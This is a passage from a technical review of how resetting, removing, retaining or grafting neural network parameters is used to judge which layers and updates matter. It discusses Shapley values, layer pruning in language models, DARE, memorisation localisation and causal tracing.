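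Spacing the layers out may help, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the successful groups also contain fewer layers. A matched control would reset an equal number of neighbouring layers. It may also be possible to reset more than half of the layers together. Zhang and colleagues tried only a few groups, and a network with 50 blocks has about 10¹⁵ possible ones.

The joint results matter for the argument about spare capacity because that argument holds only if all the parameters left out of the count can be reset to their initial values at the same time. Low scores for layers reset separately don't establish this.

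A network can fail when several layers are reset together even if the task doesn't require training all of them. The 152-layer network did nearly as well on CIFAR-10 when the later blocks of each stage were frozen at their initial values throughout training, because the other layers could adapt to them.

### Single and multiple lesions

Most evidence on whether testing components jointly changes their ranking comes from removing them, not resetting them. The clearest case comes from *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, in which Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a tiny network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They silenced its neurons and connections one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

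Removing neuron 0 on its own, along with all eleven of its connections, had almost no effect, yet this neuron had the highest Shapley value of all the neurons. Cutting only its connection to itself, which was the most important single connection by both measures, ruined the game.

Neuron 0 represents the action of doing nothing. Neuron −4 excites it, and neuron 0's connection to itself inhibits it. Without the self-connection, the input from neuron −4 makes neuron 0 too active and the player freezes. Cutting that input as well restores the score. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second injury reverses the harm of the first. Resets can have a similar effect. In Li and Banerjee's experiments, accuracy rose again once they had reset enough of the weights.

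Single lesions and Shapley values measure different things, which is a fairer description than Fakhar and Hilgetag's conclusion that single lesions give biased results. A single lesion correctly shows whether the intact network can do without neuron 0. The Shapley value also counts the neuron's contribution to networks with many other parts missing, and those networks are never used to play the game in practice. For resets, the corresponding networks mix trained and untrained layers, and many of these networks may perform no better than chance.

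Shapley values have a clearer advantage for finding a set of components that matter together. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimated them for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, removing a filter by fixing its output at its average value. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. For single classes such as zebras, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values together also did more damage than removing the filters that had done the most damage when removed one at a time.

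### Layers of language models

*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) compares the effects of removing one layer at a time with estimated Shapley values in two Llama 3 models and Mixtral 8x7B. It counts the attention part and the MLP of each block as separate layers. A few layers near the input stood out on both measures. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, removing any one of three such layers lowered accuracy by 29.3% on average, often to the level of guessing, while removing any other layer lowered it by 1.6% on average.

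Those single scores can't be shares of the model's performance. If removing any one of the three layers can reduce the model to guessing, their scores add up to about three times its performance above chance, as in the teamwork model. By Shapley value, these three layers account for 29.1% of the total and the other layers for 70.9%. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi suggest that the other layers have overlapping functions, though they didn't measure interactions directly.

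In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared the real rise in loss when groups of layers are skipped together with the sum of the rises when each group is skipped alone. They divided four language models into groups of two layers (one layer in places) and skipped every combination of up to six groups, or four in the largest model, which required about 53,000 evaluations of pruned models. The table gives the average gap between the real rise and the sum, as a percentage of the average real rise.

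| Model | Two groups removed | Largest number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21 | 50 (six groups) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15 | 31 (six groups) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 25 (six groups) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11 | 22 (four groups) |

Each model had three to five critical groups, usually near the input, whose removal more than doubled perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token. Critical groups had strongly negative interactions, because once removing one group has badly damaged the model, removing a second can't do much more harm. A negative interaction can therefore result from this limit on damage alone, so it doesn't prove that two layers cooperate closely.

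For all other groups, removing two near each other did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This excess shrank as the groups got farther apart and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. As a result, when Su and colleagues removed four or more groups, the best set to remove was always spread over two or three separate stretches of the network. Removing the best single stretch instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher.

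With three groups removed, pairwise interactions accounted for only 52% to 76% of the departure from additivity, and larger combinations mattered more as more groups were removed. Using only single and pairwise effects to choose which layers to remove gave results 189 to 226,000 times worse than the best choice, because the large negative interactions of critical layers made removing several of them look harmless.

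The interactions also depend on the intervention. When Su and colleagues replaced each missing stretch with a linear map fitted to its inputs and outputs, the non-additive share in Qwen3-1.7B fell from 62% to 36% at the largest number of removals, among the combinations they could repair. The best choice then became one stretch, or sometimes two. The exact numbers for skipped layers therefore shouldn't be applied to resets. *TACTICL* (2026) finds the same kind of dependence in exact Shapley values for the layers of a model that makes predictions from tables, even though these values average over all orders. When layers are deleted, the first layer is the most important to keep, but when they are substituted, the first few are safe to compress.

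### The cost of testing combinations

For a network with 50 layers, scoring every pair of layers takes 1,225 evaluations in addition to the 50 for single layers, which is still practical for many models. Exact Shapley values require the loss for all 2⁵⁰ combinations of trained and reset layers, which would take about 36 million years at one evaluation per second.

The usual alternative is to sample random orders. Each order requires about one evaluation per group and yields one contribution for every group, so 1,000 orders of 50 layers take about 50,000 evaluations. The number grows quickly as the components get smaller. In a network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter. Ghorbani and Zou reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters by concentrating on those that might be in the top hundred. They cut the computation roughly another tenfold by skipping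 networks missing so many filters that they no longer worked.

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi took a bigger shortcut, removing at most four neighbouring layers at a time. By their formula, a model with 64 layers then needs 248 evaluations. They acknowledge that this overestimates the values but expect the ranking to stay accurate. That is doubtful, because the method measures only what a layer adds when nearly all the others are present. The estimates are therefore closer to single-removal scores than to true Shapley values, and they miss any backup that appears only when many layers are gone.

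In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict how well a language model would perform with any given set of layers missing, then estimated Shapley values from the predictions. Deleting the lowest-valued layers together often worked well, but not always. Removing 12 layers this way from LLaMA-2-7B gave a perplexity of 38.1 on WikiText-2, compared with 58.1 for a simpler method that deletes one layer at a time and remeasures the rest after each deletion. On LLaMA-3-8B the simpler method did better, with 126.9 against 304.5.

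A Shapley value averages over groups of every size, so it may not identify the best set of twelve layers to remove. Resetting a particular set of layers together and measuring the loss tests directly whether that set can be reset, and takes a single evaluation.

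## Removing an update compared with keeping only that update

Retention, the opposite of a reset, keeps the update to one group of parameters and resets the rest. In a network trained from scratch, this leaves one trained layer among random ones, so the network may perform at chance whatever that layer has learned. The test is much more informative after fine-tuning because the reset parameters return to their values in a working pretrained model.

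### Necessity and sufficiency

Let A be a metric where higher is better, such as accuracy, and let θ⁰ and θ* be the pretrained and fine-tuned values. The two tests are

cost of removal(S) = A(θ*) − A(θ* with S reset)

recovery(S) = (A(θ⁰ with the update of S added) − A(θ⁰)) / (A(θ*) − A(θ⁰))

With loss, where lower is better, each subtraction runs the other way, and the cost of removal is the ordinary reset score.

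Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss from 1.50 to 0.50. Resetting one group of parameters then raises the loss by 0.10, to 0.60, which is a tenth of the gain from fine-tuning. Keeping only that group's update gives a loss of 0.70, which recovers (1.50 − 0.70) / 1.00, or 80%, of the gain.

Removing an update tests how necessary it is to a model that has all the other updates, while keeping only that update tests how far it is sufficient when added to the pretrained model. Both results depend on the rest of the network. A recovery of 80% doesn't mean that the group of parameters can do 80% of the task by itself, because the pretrained model still does most of the processing.

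Keeping only S is the same as resetting everything except S, so

recovery(S) = 1 − normalised score(everything except S)

A high recovery therefore means that removing all the other updates together does little harm. We can't tell this from the separate reset score of S, as we saw with the backup and teamwork models.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for a single network block. Its sufficiency test copies a component's activation from one input into the processing of another, and its necessity test removes the component's weights. The two test results depend on different quantities, and neither bounds the other without further assumptions. For example, a component can be sufficient but not necessary if another component can take over when it is removed.

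### Both tests on CLIP

Liao and colleagues ran both tests on CLIP models in five settings. In four, they fine-tuned a large version of CLIP to recognise 13 patterns in synthetic financial charts, 102 kinds of flower, 10 types of land use in satellite pictures (EuroSAT) or 100 aircraft models. In the fifth, they repeated the flower task with a smaller version. They tuned only the last six blocks of the part that processes images and left the text part unchanged.

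The three main groups of updates were those to the value and output weights of attention (VO), the query and key weights of attention (QK), and the MLP weights. The VO weights determine what information attention passes on, and the QK weights determine where that information comes from. Keeping only the updates to the normalisation layers recovered none of the gain in accuracy.

| Setting | Accuracy before and after tuning (%) | Cost of removing VO (points) | Recovery from VO (%) | Cost of removing MLP (points) | Recovery from MLP (%) |
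|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6 → 98.5 | 0.0 | 81 | 1.4 | 99 |
| Flowers | 78.7 → 99.0 | 1.5 | 55 | 5.0 | 86 |
| EuroSAT | 47.0 → 97.7 | 1.0 | 87 | 2.4 | 96 |
| Aircraft | 31.1 → 74.3 | 6.1 | 43 | 12.7 | 68 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7 → 97.4 | 3.0 | 44 | 12.4 | 81 |

On charts, resetting the VO updates leaves accuracy at 98.5%, but adding only those updates to the pretrained model raises accuracy from 13.6% to 82.2%. The MLP updates can do nearly everything the VO updates can, so the tuned model stays accurate without the VO updates.

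The aircraft task is harder, and the contrast there is weaker. Removing the VO updates lowers the score by 6.1 points, and keeping only them recovers 43% of the gain. Keeping only one group of updates, whichever it is, falls well short of the full model, and removing either group clearly lowers the score.

Liao and colleagues count a drop of up to five points as low. This threshold is hard to compare across tasks because the possible gain from fine-tuning varies so much. Removing the MLP updates on flowers causes a drop of 4.95 points, which is just within the threshold but is 24% of what fine-tuning gained. The 6.05-point drop from removing the VO updates on aircraft exceeds the threshold, although it is only 14% of the gain on that task. The normalised score avoids this problem by dividing the drop by the gain.

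Keeping only the VO updates recovered more than 25% of the gain in all five settings, which contradicted Liao and colleagues' initial hypothesis. They had expected that removing the VO updates would do little harm and that keeping only these updates would recover at most 25% of the gain, while keeping only the MLP updates would recover at least half. If they had run only the removal test, the chart result would have seemed to confirm that VO updates contribute little. They added the analyses of loss, margin and random subsets after seeing the accuracy results.

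### Accuracy, loss and margin disagree

Removing the MLP updates on charts lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points, but it cuts the average margin, which is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, by two thirds, from 7.58 to 2.50. Removing the VO updates clearly lowers the margin in all five settings. It clearly raises the loss in three of them, with no clear change on charts or EuroSAT.

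The metric also affects whether the groups look like backups for each other. For each metric, the table gives the recovery from the VO updates and then the sum of the recoveries from VO, QK and MLP.

| Setting | VO: accuracy (%) | VO: loss (%) | VO: margin (%) | Sum: accuracy (%) | Sum: loss (%) | Sum: margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 81 | 75 | 28 | 213 | 220 | 112 |
| Flowers | 55 | 63 | 26 | 161 | 175 | 96 |
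| EuroSAT | 87 | 82 | 23 | 218 | 227 | 93 |
| Aircraft | 43 | 51 | 27 | 130 | 144 | 84 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 44 | 49 | 24 | 138 | 145 | 96 |

Measured by accuracy or loss, the shares of the gain recovered by the three groups add up to far more than 100%, which suggests a lot of overlap. Measured by margin, they add up to close to 100%, about what one would expect if each group added its own separate share.

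Accuracy can make two updates look like backups for each other even when their effects on the margin don't interact. Suppose the pretrained model gives the correct class a margin of −2, and each of two updates adds 3. The margin is 1 with either update and 4 with both, so the model answers correctly in all three cases. Removing either update therefore doesn't lower accuracy, and keeping only that update recovers all of the improvement, although each update contributes half of the increase in margin in both tests. Cross-entropy behaves much like accuracy here because it's already close to zero once the margin is large.

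Much of the redundancy that Liao and colleagues report may therefore come from margins larger than a correct answer requires. The sums don't prove that the groups act independently, since positive and negative interactions can cancel, but they do show that whether updates count as redundant depends on the metric as well as the model. Accuracy is the right metric if only the answer matters, but the margin is more informative about what an update does inside the model.

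### Random subsets and shared corrections

Liao and colleagues compared the VO weights with ten random subsets of the updates, because high recovery would mean little if any subset did as well. In each layer, each subset kept as many individual weight changes as there are VO weights, which is a sixth of the changes in the attention and MLP matrices. They reset all biases and normalisation layers to their pretrained values.

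The VO weights recovered more of the loss improvement than all ten random subsets in every setting. On average, they recovered 75% on charts, against 56% for the random subsets, and 50% on aircraft, against 28%. Beating all ten subsets is hardly stronger evidence than beating one, because each subset contains so many weights that the ten recoveries in a setting differ by at most 0.3 percentage points.

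The comparison also puts the random subsets at a disadvantage. Keeping a random sixth of the weight changes produces, on average, only a sixth of the change in each layer's output, while the VO weights keep their full effect on what attention passes on. Liao and colleagues did not scale up the random subsets to correct for this or match the overall size of the updates. The result shows that the VO weights do better than an equal number of scattered weights when all changes are kept at their trained size, but not that they would do better than a properly scaled random subset.

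Keeping only a random sixth of the weight changes from fine-tuning recovers more than half of the loss improvement on charts and EuroSAT. What these models learned during fine-tuning isn't confined to one type of weight.

Liao and colleagues also asked whether the VO and MLP updates correct the same mistakes. On charts, 79% of the pretrained model's errors were corrected both when only the VO update was kept and when only the MLP update was kept. This share was 81% on EuroSAT, 52% on flowers, 40% with the smaller model and 25% on aircraft. Some overlap is inevitable when each update alone corrects most errors. On charts, the overlap was only 1.8 points higher than if the two sets of corrections were independent, compared with 11.4 points on aircraft. Even the larger excess doesn't show that the two updates work in the same way, because some pictures may be easy to correct.

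The two partly tuned models gave the same wrong answer to 448 of the 1,379 aircraft pictures that the pretrained model had misclassified, and both were right on only 345. Counting how often two models agree would therefore overstate how much useful learning they share.

Liao and colleagues also removed directions in the VO weights whose content matched words for the task. Removing 56 such directions from the fully tuned chart model lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. A similar removal from the model with only VO updates lowered accuracy by about 31 points more than removing random directions did. The MLP updates apparently hid most of the damage in the full model. These edits also removed parts of the pretrained weights, so they aren't pure resets.

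### Conclusions from removal alone

Many studies of fine-tuned language models use only one of the two tests for a given group of parameters. In *Learning to Foresee*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied models trained for reasoning by reinforcement learning or by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. They found that resetting the embeddings, the table that converts tokens into numbers, hardly changed the results on competition mathematics, and concluded that the embedding updates contribute little to the gains in reasoning.

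For the other layers, Cai and colleagues used a form of retention, adding the updates of a few neighbouring layers at a time to the base model. Middle layers brought the largest gains, and MLP updates generally helped more than attention updates. They did not run this second test on the embeddings. The embedding updates may well be unimportant, but the chart experiment shows that removing an update can leave performance unchanged even when keeping only that update recovers most of the gain.

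Removing updates can also improve a model. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama models to answer factual questions without looking anything up. Models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than those trained on 240. They then removed up to 90% of the updates, starting with the parameters that had changed most. This did no harm and sometimes improved performance by more than 10%.

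Resetting such a large set together is stronger evidence than many small separate resets, because it also tests the effect of keeping only the remaining updates. The result shows that those updates, together with the pretrained model, are enough to answer these questions. The other updates may still have had an effect. Where resetting them improved performance, their effect was harmful, probably because they interfered with facts already stored in the pretrained model.

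### Model grafting

Retention can also start from the opposite end, by searching for a small set of updates that is sufficient. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call this model grafting. A mask γ has a 1 for each parameter that keeps its fine-tuned value and a 0 for each that returns to its pretrained value:

grafted values = initial values + γ · update

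They learned the mask by gradient descent while keeping both sets of weights fixed. The mask started with the 0.001% of parameters that had moved most. Gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice, so they replaced each choice with a number between 0 and 1 and took 100 steps to lower the task loss. The region stayed small because the mask started sparse and they took few steps.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a small language model, and 13 classification tasks. With about 4,000 training examples, regions containing at most 0.01% of the parameters (fewer than 8,500) kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Average performance fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks that compare two sentences.

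The 95% is a share of the fine-tuned model's performance, not of the gain from fine-tuning. On QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, accuracy was 88.0% after fine-tuning and 84.7% after grafting, or 96% of the fine-tuned accuracy. If the pretrained model was guessing, with 50% accuracy, then grafting recovered 34.7 of the 38.0 points gained by fine-tuning, or 91%, which is still a lot for so few parameters.

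At this size, choosing the region at random or by how far each parameter moved worked much worse. Keeping only the biases also worked much worse, even though training only the biases from the start works well. So the parameters that can learn a task when trained alone are not always the ones responsible for performance on it after ordinary fine-tuning.

Learning a mask is a kind of training, as Zhou and colleagues showed with their masked MNIST network. The grafting result shows that there is a tiny sufficient set of updates and that gradient descent can find it. There may be many other such sets, and the tuned model may not depend on the one found.

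Grafting, which reset 99.99% of the parameters, slightly reduced accuracy but improved the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The average calibration error fell from 7.5% to 2.5% on single-sentence tasks and from 13.2% to 3.6% on the other tasks.

The size of the region depends partly on how the model was trained. Panigrahi and colleagues found sparse regions after fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent, but not with AdamW, a more common optimiser for language models. They could also find sparse regions with AdamW when they added a small penalty on the total movement of the parameters during training.

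### Grafting at particular words

An ordinary graft uses the same mixture of fine-tuned and pretrained weights for the whole text. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) change the mixture from token to token. A transformer normally applies the same weights at every position, so an experimenter can use the fine-tuned weights at some positions and the pretrained weights at others. Later positions then receive, through attention, what the chosen weights produced at earlier positions.

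Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors had starred together. They then gave each model a sentence that named one actor and stopped just before the other's name. They counted an answer as correct if the right next token was among the model's five most likely predictions.

The fine-tuned weights can supply the new fact in two places. In what Nief and colleagues call enrichment, they add information about the co-star to the model's internal representation as it processes the first actor's name. In recall, they retrieve the co-star at the last token before the answer, without that information having been added earlier.

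A model with fine-tuned weights at both places and pretrained weights everywhere else performed nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned model. Using fine-tuned weights at only one of the places was sometimes enough for good performance, depending on the model and the sentence. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

The complementary grafts tested necessity. When every position except the name and the last token used fine-tuned weights, accuracy was close to zero in all four models, so the models need at least one of the two routes. When only the last token used pretrained weights, accuracy was again near zero in three models but much higher in GPT-2 XL, where tokens between the name and the end can apparently extract the fact and pass it on. A removal test on GPT-2 XL alone would have made recall look much less important than it is in the other three models.

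Nief and colleagues changed the baseline to help separate the facts from the format of the task. Language models that learn "A starred with B" often can't complete "B starred with A", so the researchers trained one model on sentences of the right form but with each relation in only one direction, and another on both directions. They then moved weights from the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, moving attention's output matrix and the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers restored most of the performance. Moving the rest of attention made little difference, because the first model already had the attention patterns the task needs.

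The main pattern also held when Gemma was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films, though each route alone was weaker. The grafts sometimes made the models favour common words such as "the", so a graft may fail because the mixed weights work badly together, not because the fact is missing.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, apply retention to even smaller units, copying the fine-tuned weights of single attention heads or MLP neurons into the base model. They measure how far this restores an internal signal associated with following instructions, which is easier to track than the quality of free text. But restoring the signal doesn't guarantee a better answer, so high recovery here doesn't mean the same thing as high recovery measured on output. Testing every neuron would take too long, so they first screen the neurons with an estimate that multiplies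 each weight's update by the gradient of the signal.

### Random dropping and rescaling

DARE resets a random selection of updates and scales up the rest. It is perhaps the clearest example of why a small performance loss after removing updates doesn't prove that they are useless. *Language Models are Super Mario* calls fine-tuning updates extremely redundant because DARE can often drop most of them, and even 99% in the 70-billion-parameter WizardMath, with little loss of performance.

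But DARE drops updates at random. Suppose we divide the updates at random into ten equal parts. If DARE works when it drops 90% of them, any one part, multiplied by ten, can replace the whole, so any nine parts are dispensable. Yet removing all ten removes everything the model learned in fine-tuning. The small loss in performance therefore shows that the parts are interchangeable after rescaling, but not that nine tenths of the learning was wasted.

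Rescaling restores the average change in each output, but the random selection still adds noise. If p is the fraction dropped and c is what a single update contributes to the output, the variance of the noise is

p / (1 − p) · (sum of all c²)

Suppose an output changes by 4 because 4,000 inputs each contribute 0.001. Dropping 90% of the contributions adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.19, or 5% of the change. Dropping 99% raises the noise to about 0.63, or 16%. If many of the contributions have opposite signs, their sum is smaller but the noise is just as large, so dropping the same fraction does more harm.

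Scaling up the remaining updates makes sense only if they are a representative sample of all the updates. When *Language Models are Super Mario* kept only the largest 30% of the updates in a 7-billion-parameter model, the model solved 46.70% of the GSM8K maths problems. Scaling those updates up reduced this to 0.37%. The largest 30% already made up more than 30% of the total change, so scaling them up made them far too large.

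In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined where randomly dropping updates fails. They dropped 99% of the fine-tuning updates to BERT, an older language model, and applied the standard correction of multiplying the remaining 1% by 100, which also magnifies the noise. Accuracy on film-review sentiment fell from 90.25% to 51.00%, about chance. Choosing a smaller multiplier with a validation set raised accuracy to 85.64%. A random 1% of the updates can therefore look worthless or nearly sufficient, depending on the multiplier. Penalising large updates during fine-tuning worked better still, giving 88.17%.

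Shiromani derived a formula for when DARE should work. It measures the damage by how far dropping shifts the model's predictions, as a share of how far fine-tuning had shifted them, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

relative damage ≈ p / ((1 − p) · ρ)

Here ρ compares the effect of the real update with that of the same update with its signs randomised. It is high when many small changes work together. The changes from random dropping are noise and don't work together in this way, so they do little harm by comparison.

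For an OLMo-2-1B update from reinforcement learning, ρ was 474. The formula predicts damage of 0.2%, 1.9% and 21% when DARE drops 50%, 90% and 99% of the update, and Shiromani measured 0.2%, 2.0% and 22%. Across six released updates, the predicted damage was right to within about a factor of two wherever it was below 0.5. Updates with ρ of about 6 or less, which was typical of ordinary supervised fine-tuning in these tests, had failed by the time DARE dropped 90%.

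Under this explanation, DARE's success means almost the opposite of redundancy. An update still works after random dropping because its many small parts push the predictions in a common direction, so a rescaled sample of them can reconstruct the whole. By the same approximation, resetting a random 90% of the OLMo update without rescaling would cause relative damage of about 0.9², or 81%, compared with 2% under DARE.

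## Whether a high score shows where a function is located

If resetting a group of parameters S destroys some behaviour B, such as writing code, it is tempting to conclude that S performs B. But other explanations fit the same result:

- S supports everything the network does, so resetting it destroys B along with every other behaviour.
- S only passes a signal on, like the layer before the wheel detector.
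- The reset gives later layers inputs of an unfamiliar size or arrangement.
- Several places would have given the same result. Resetting another group might destroy B just as thoroughly.

A higher score doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because a layer that supports everything will often have the highest score, as the first layer does in the MNIST networks.

### Memorised pictures

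Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, used resets to look for where image classifiers memorise individual training pictures. They gave 10% of the pictures a random wrong label. A network can learn that a particular picture of a frog is labelled "truck" only by memorising it, so accuracy on these pictures, scored against the wrong labels, measures memorisation. Earlier studies had suggested that memorisation happens in the last few layers.

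Maini and colleagues trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST or photographs of house numbers. They saved a checkpoint at every epoch, rewound one layer or block at a time, and measured accuracy separately on the correctly labelled and mislabelled training pictures.

Rewinding the final layers had little effect on the memorised pictures. Which layers were critical depended on the architecture and the dataset. In ResNet-50, for example, the third group of blocks mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST.

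The layers that were critical for the mislabelled pictures were also critical for the correctly labelled ones, which suggests that the network needs those layers to classify pictures in general. With scores for the mislabelled pictures alone, the layers would have looked like stores of memorised labels. The comparison doesn't rule out that they also store some labels, so Maini and colleagues added a stronger test.

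### Resetting a layer and retraining it

In the stronger test, they reset one layer to its initial values and froze all the others. They then trained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on correctly labelled pictures only and tested the network on the mislabelled ones.

The retrained layer has no information about the wrong labels, because it starts from random values and is retrained without the mislabelled pictures. If the network still gives the wrong labels it had memorised, the information must be in the other layers. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving the memorised wrong labels for nearly 100% of the mislabelled pictures.

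This procedure separates two effects that a plain reset score combines. Retraining the layer on correctly labelled pictures can teach it to produce outputs that the rest of the network can use, but it can't teach it the memorised wrong labels, such as "truck" for a particular picture of a frog. Any damage that this retraining repairs therefore came from losing the general processing or the right output format, not from losing the memorised labels.

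If accuracy on the mislabelled pictures returns, the network didn't need that layer's trained values to remember them. But the layer may have been unnecessary even if accuracy doesn't return, because many different settings of a layer classify the correctly labelled pictures equally well, and retraining may find one that doesn't work with the information stored elsewhere in the network.

When layer 5 of a ResNet-9 trained on MNIST was reset and retrained, accuracy on the mislabelled pictures rose above 70% during retraining but finished below 10%. The peak shows that the other layers held most of the memorised labels, though the final accuracy alone would have suggested the opposite. Maini and colleagues explain this limit clearly, but their appendix describes layers 4 and 5 as important for memorising mislabelled examples, which the test can't establish.

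A successful recovery shows that the other layers contain enough information, but it doesn't rule out that the original layer held a second copy.

Maini and colleagues also retrained each layer on typical pictures only, then ran the test on unusual pictures with correct labels. Every layer passed. This is weaker evidence about memorisation, because a network can sometimes classify an unusual picture correctly without having memorised it, but it can't work out a random wrong label.

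### Memorisation in a few neurons

Since no layer stood out, Maini and colleagues examined individual neurons, or whole channels in convolutional layers. For each of 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, they silenced neurons one at a time until the network changed its answer. At each step, they used gradients to choose the neuron that mattered most for that picture and least for a random batch of others.

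Changing the network's answer took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Fewer than ten were enough for more than 90% of the mislabelled pictures. The neurons were scattered across the network, in similar layers for both kinds of picture. Maini and colleagues conclude that a few neurons in various layers are responsible for memorising each example.

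The network may also be less confident about memorised labels, in which case a smaller amount of any kind of damage would be enough to change its answer. Comparing pictures with equal margins would test this. Silencing the neurons for a mislabelled picture did less harm to the rest of the training set than silencing those for a correctly labelled one. This could be because the neurons are specialised, or because the experimenters silenced only a third as many.

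Their last experiment gives better evidence of location because they chose the location in advance. They reserved some channels for particular training pictures and switched each channel on only for its own pictures. Removing all the reserved channels after training lowered accuracy on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures fell much less, from 99.9% to 90.8%, and accuracy on new pictures rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

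### A coding region in language models

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, found small sets of weights that language models need for programming. Instead of resetting the weights, they set them to zero, which removes everything the weights did.

The weights were ranked by the absolute value of each weight multiplied by its gradient of the loss on computer code. With a cutoff of 0.5%, for example, the region consists of the weights that are in the top 0.5% for code but not in the top 0.5% for Wikipedia text. It therefore contains at most 0.5% of the weights in the transformer layers.

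The comparison group, a magnitude-matched control, contains as many weights from each weight matrix as the region does, with the same distribution of absolute values, but none of the region's own weights. If removing the region does more harm than removing the control, neither the number of weights nor their size can explain the difference.

The table gives the results at 0.5%. HumanEval tests programming, GSM8K tests maths, and HellaSwag consists of multiple-choice questions about how a passage continues. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

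| Model | Weights removed | HumanEval (%) | GSM8K (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| | Region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| | Control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.26 |
| | Region | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.84 |
| | Control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.28 |
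| | Region | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.47 |
| | Control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.94 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the region eliminates coding ability, while removing the control causes only a three-point drop, so it clearly matters which weights one removes. But the region isn't specific to coding, because the maths score also falls, from 81.5% to 18.0%. Kum and colleagues call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". It looks more specific in the other two models, where maths falls by 22 and 13 points. In Mistral-7B, however, even removing the control causes a 15-point drop.

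Coding could also be the first ability to fail in any damaged model. One wrong line can make a program fail, but a model can still pick the right ending from a list when its predictions have become less accurate. Removing the region from Llama-3.1-8B raises the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.61 per token, compared with 0.13 for the control, so it does more general damage.

The results for smaller regions are evidence against this explanation. Removing the top 0.1% from Llama-3.1-8B gives a perplexity of 15.48, about the same as removing 0.5%, but the model still scores 28.7% on HumanEval. Enlarging the region therefore destroys the remaining coding ability without further harming general text prediction. The GSM8K score also falls, from 40.5% to 18.0%, so the region may support something that coding and maths share, such as keeping a long chain of steps consistent.

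The case would be much stronger if removing one set of weights destroyed coding but spared maths, and removing another did the reverse, because one task being more fragile than the other couldn't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

### The same effect from different weights

Kum and colleagues also tested whether a region still matters after the model is changed. They stored the weights in fewer bits, pruned 30% of them, or compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to each weight matrix. This gave 21 pairs of original and changed models. Removing the originally selected weights from the changed model reduced its HumanEval score to zero or close to it in nearly every pair.

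A region selected afresh in each changed model, however, contained only 22% to 73% of the original weights, with a median of about 60%. Sampling noise can't explain this, because repeating the selection on the same model with different text recovered over 92% on average. A region can thus remain an effective target even when the method would now select many different weights.

Removing the weights common to the old and new regions did more damage than removing either non-shared set in 20 of the 21 pairs, but it reduced the HumanEval score to zero in only four. The exact list of weights therefore depends partly on the selection method and the version of the model, so it would be a mistake to treat one list as the unique location of coding. Kum and colleagues ran each condition only once, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

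### Locating a fact and editing it

If a method correctly locates a fact in a model, the weights at that location should be a good place to edit that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters.

They located the facts with causal tracing. For a prompt such as "Paris is located in", this method adds random noise to the model's representation of "Paris", which makes the correct answer unlikely. It then copies activations from a run without the noise into a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Like retention, causal tracing tests whether a component is sufficient, but it restores activations instead of parameters.

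Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that edits one weight matrix in a chosen layer, to replace each fact with a false one. The tracing results alone explained only 1.6% of the variation in editing success. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

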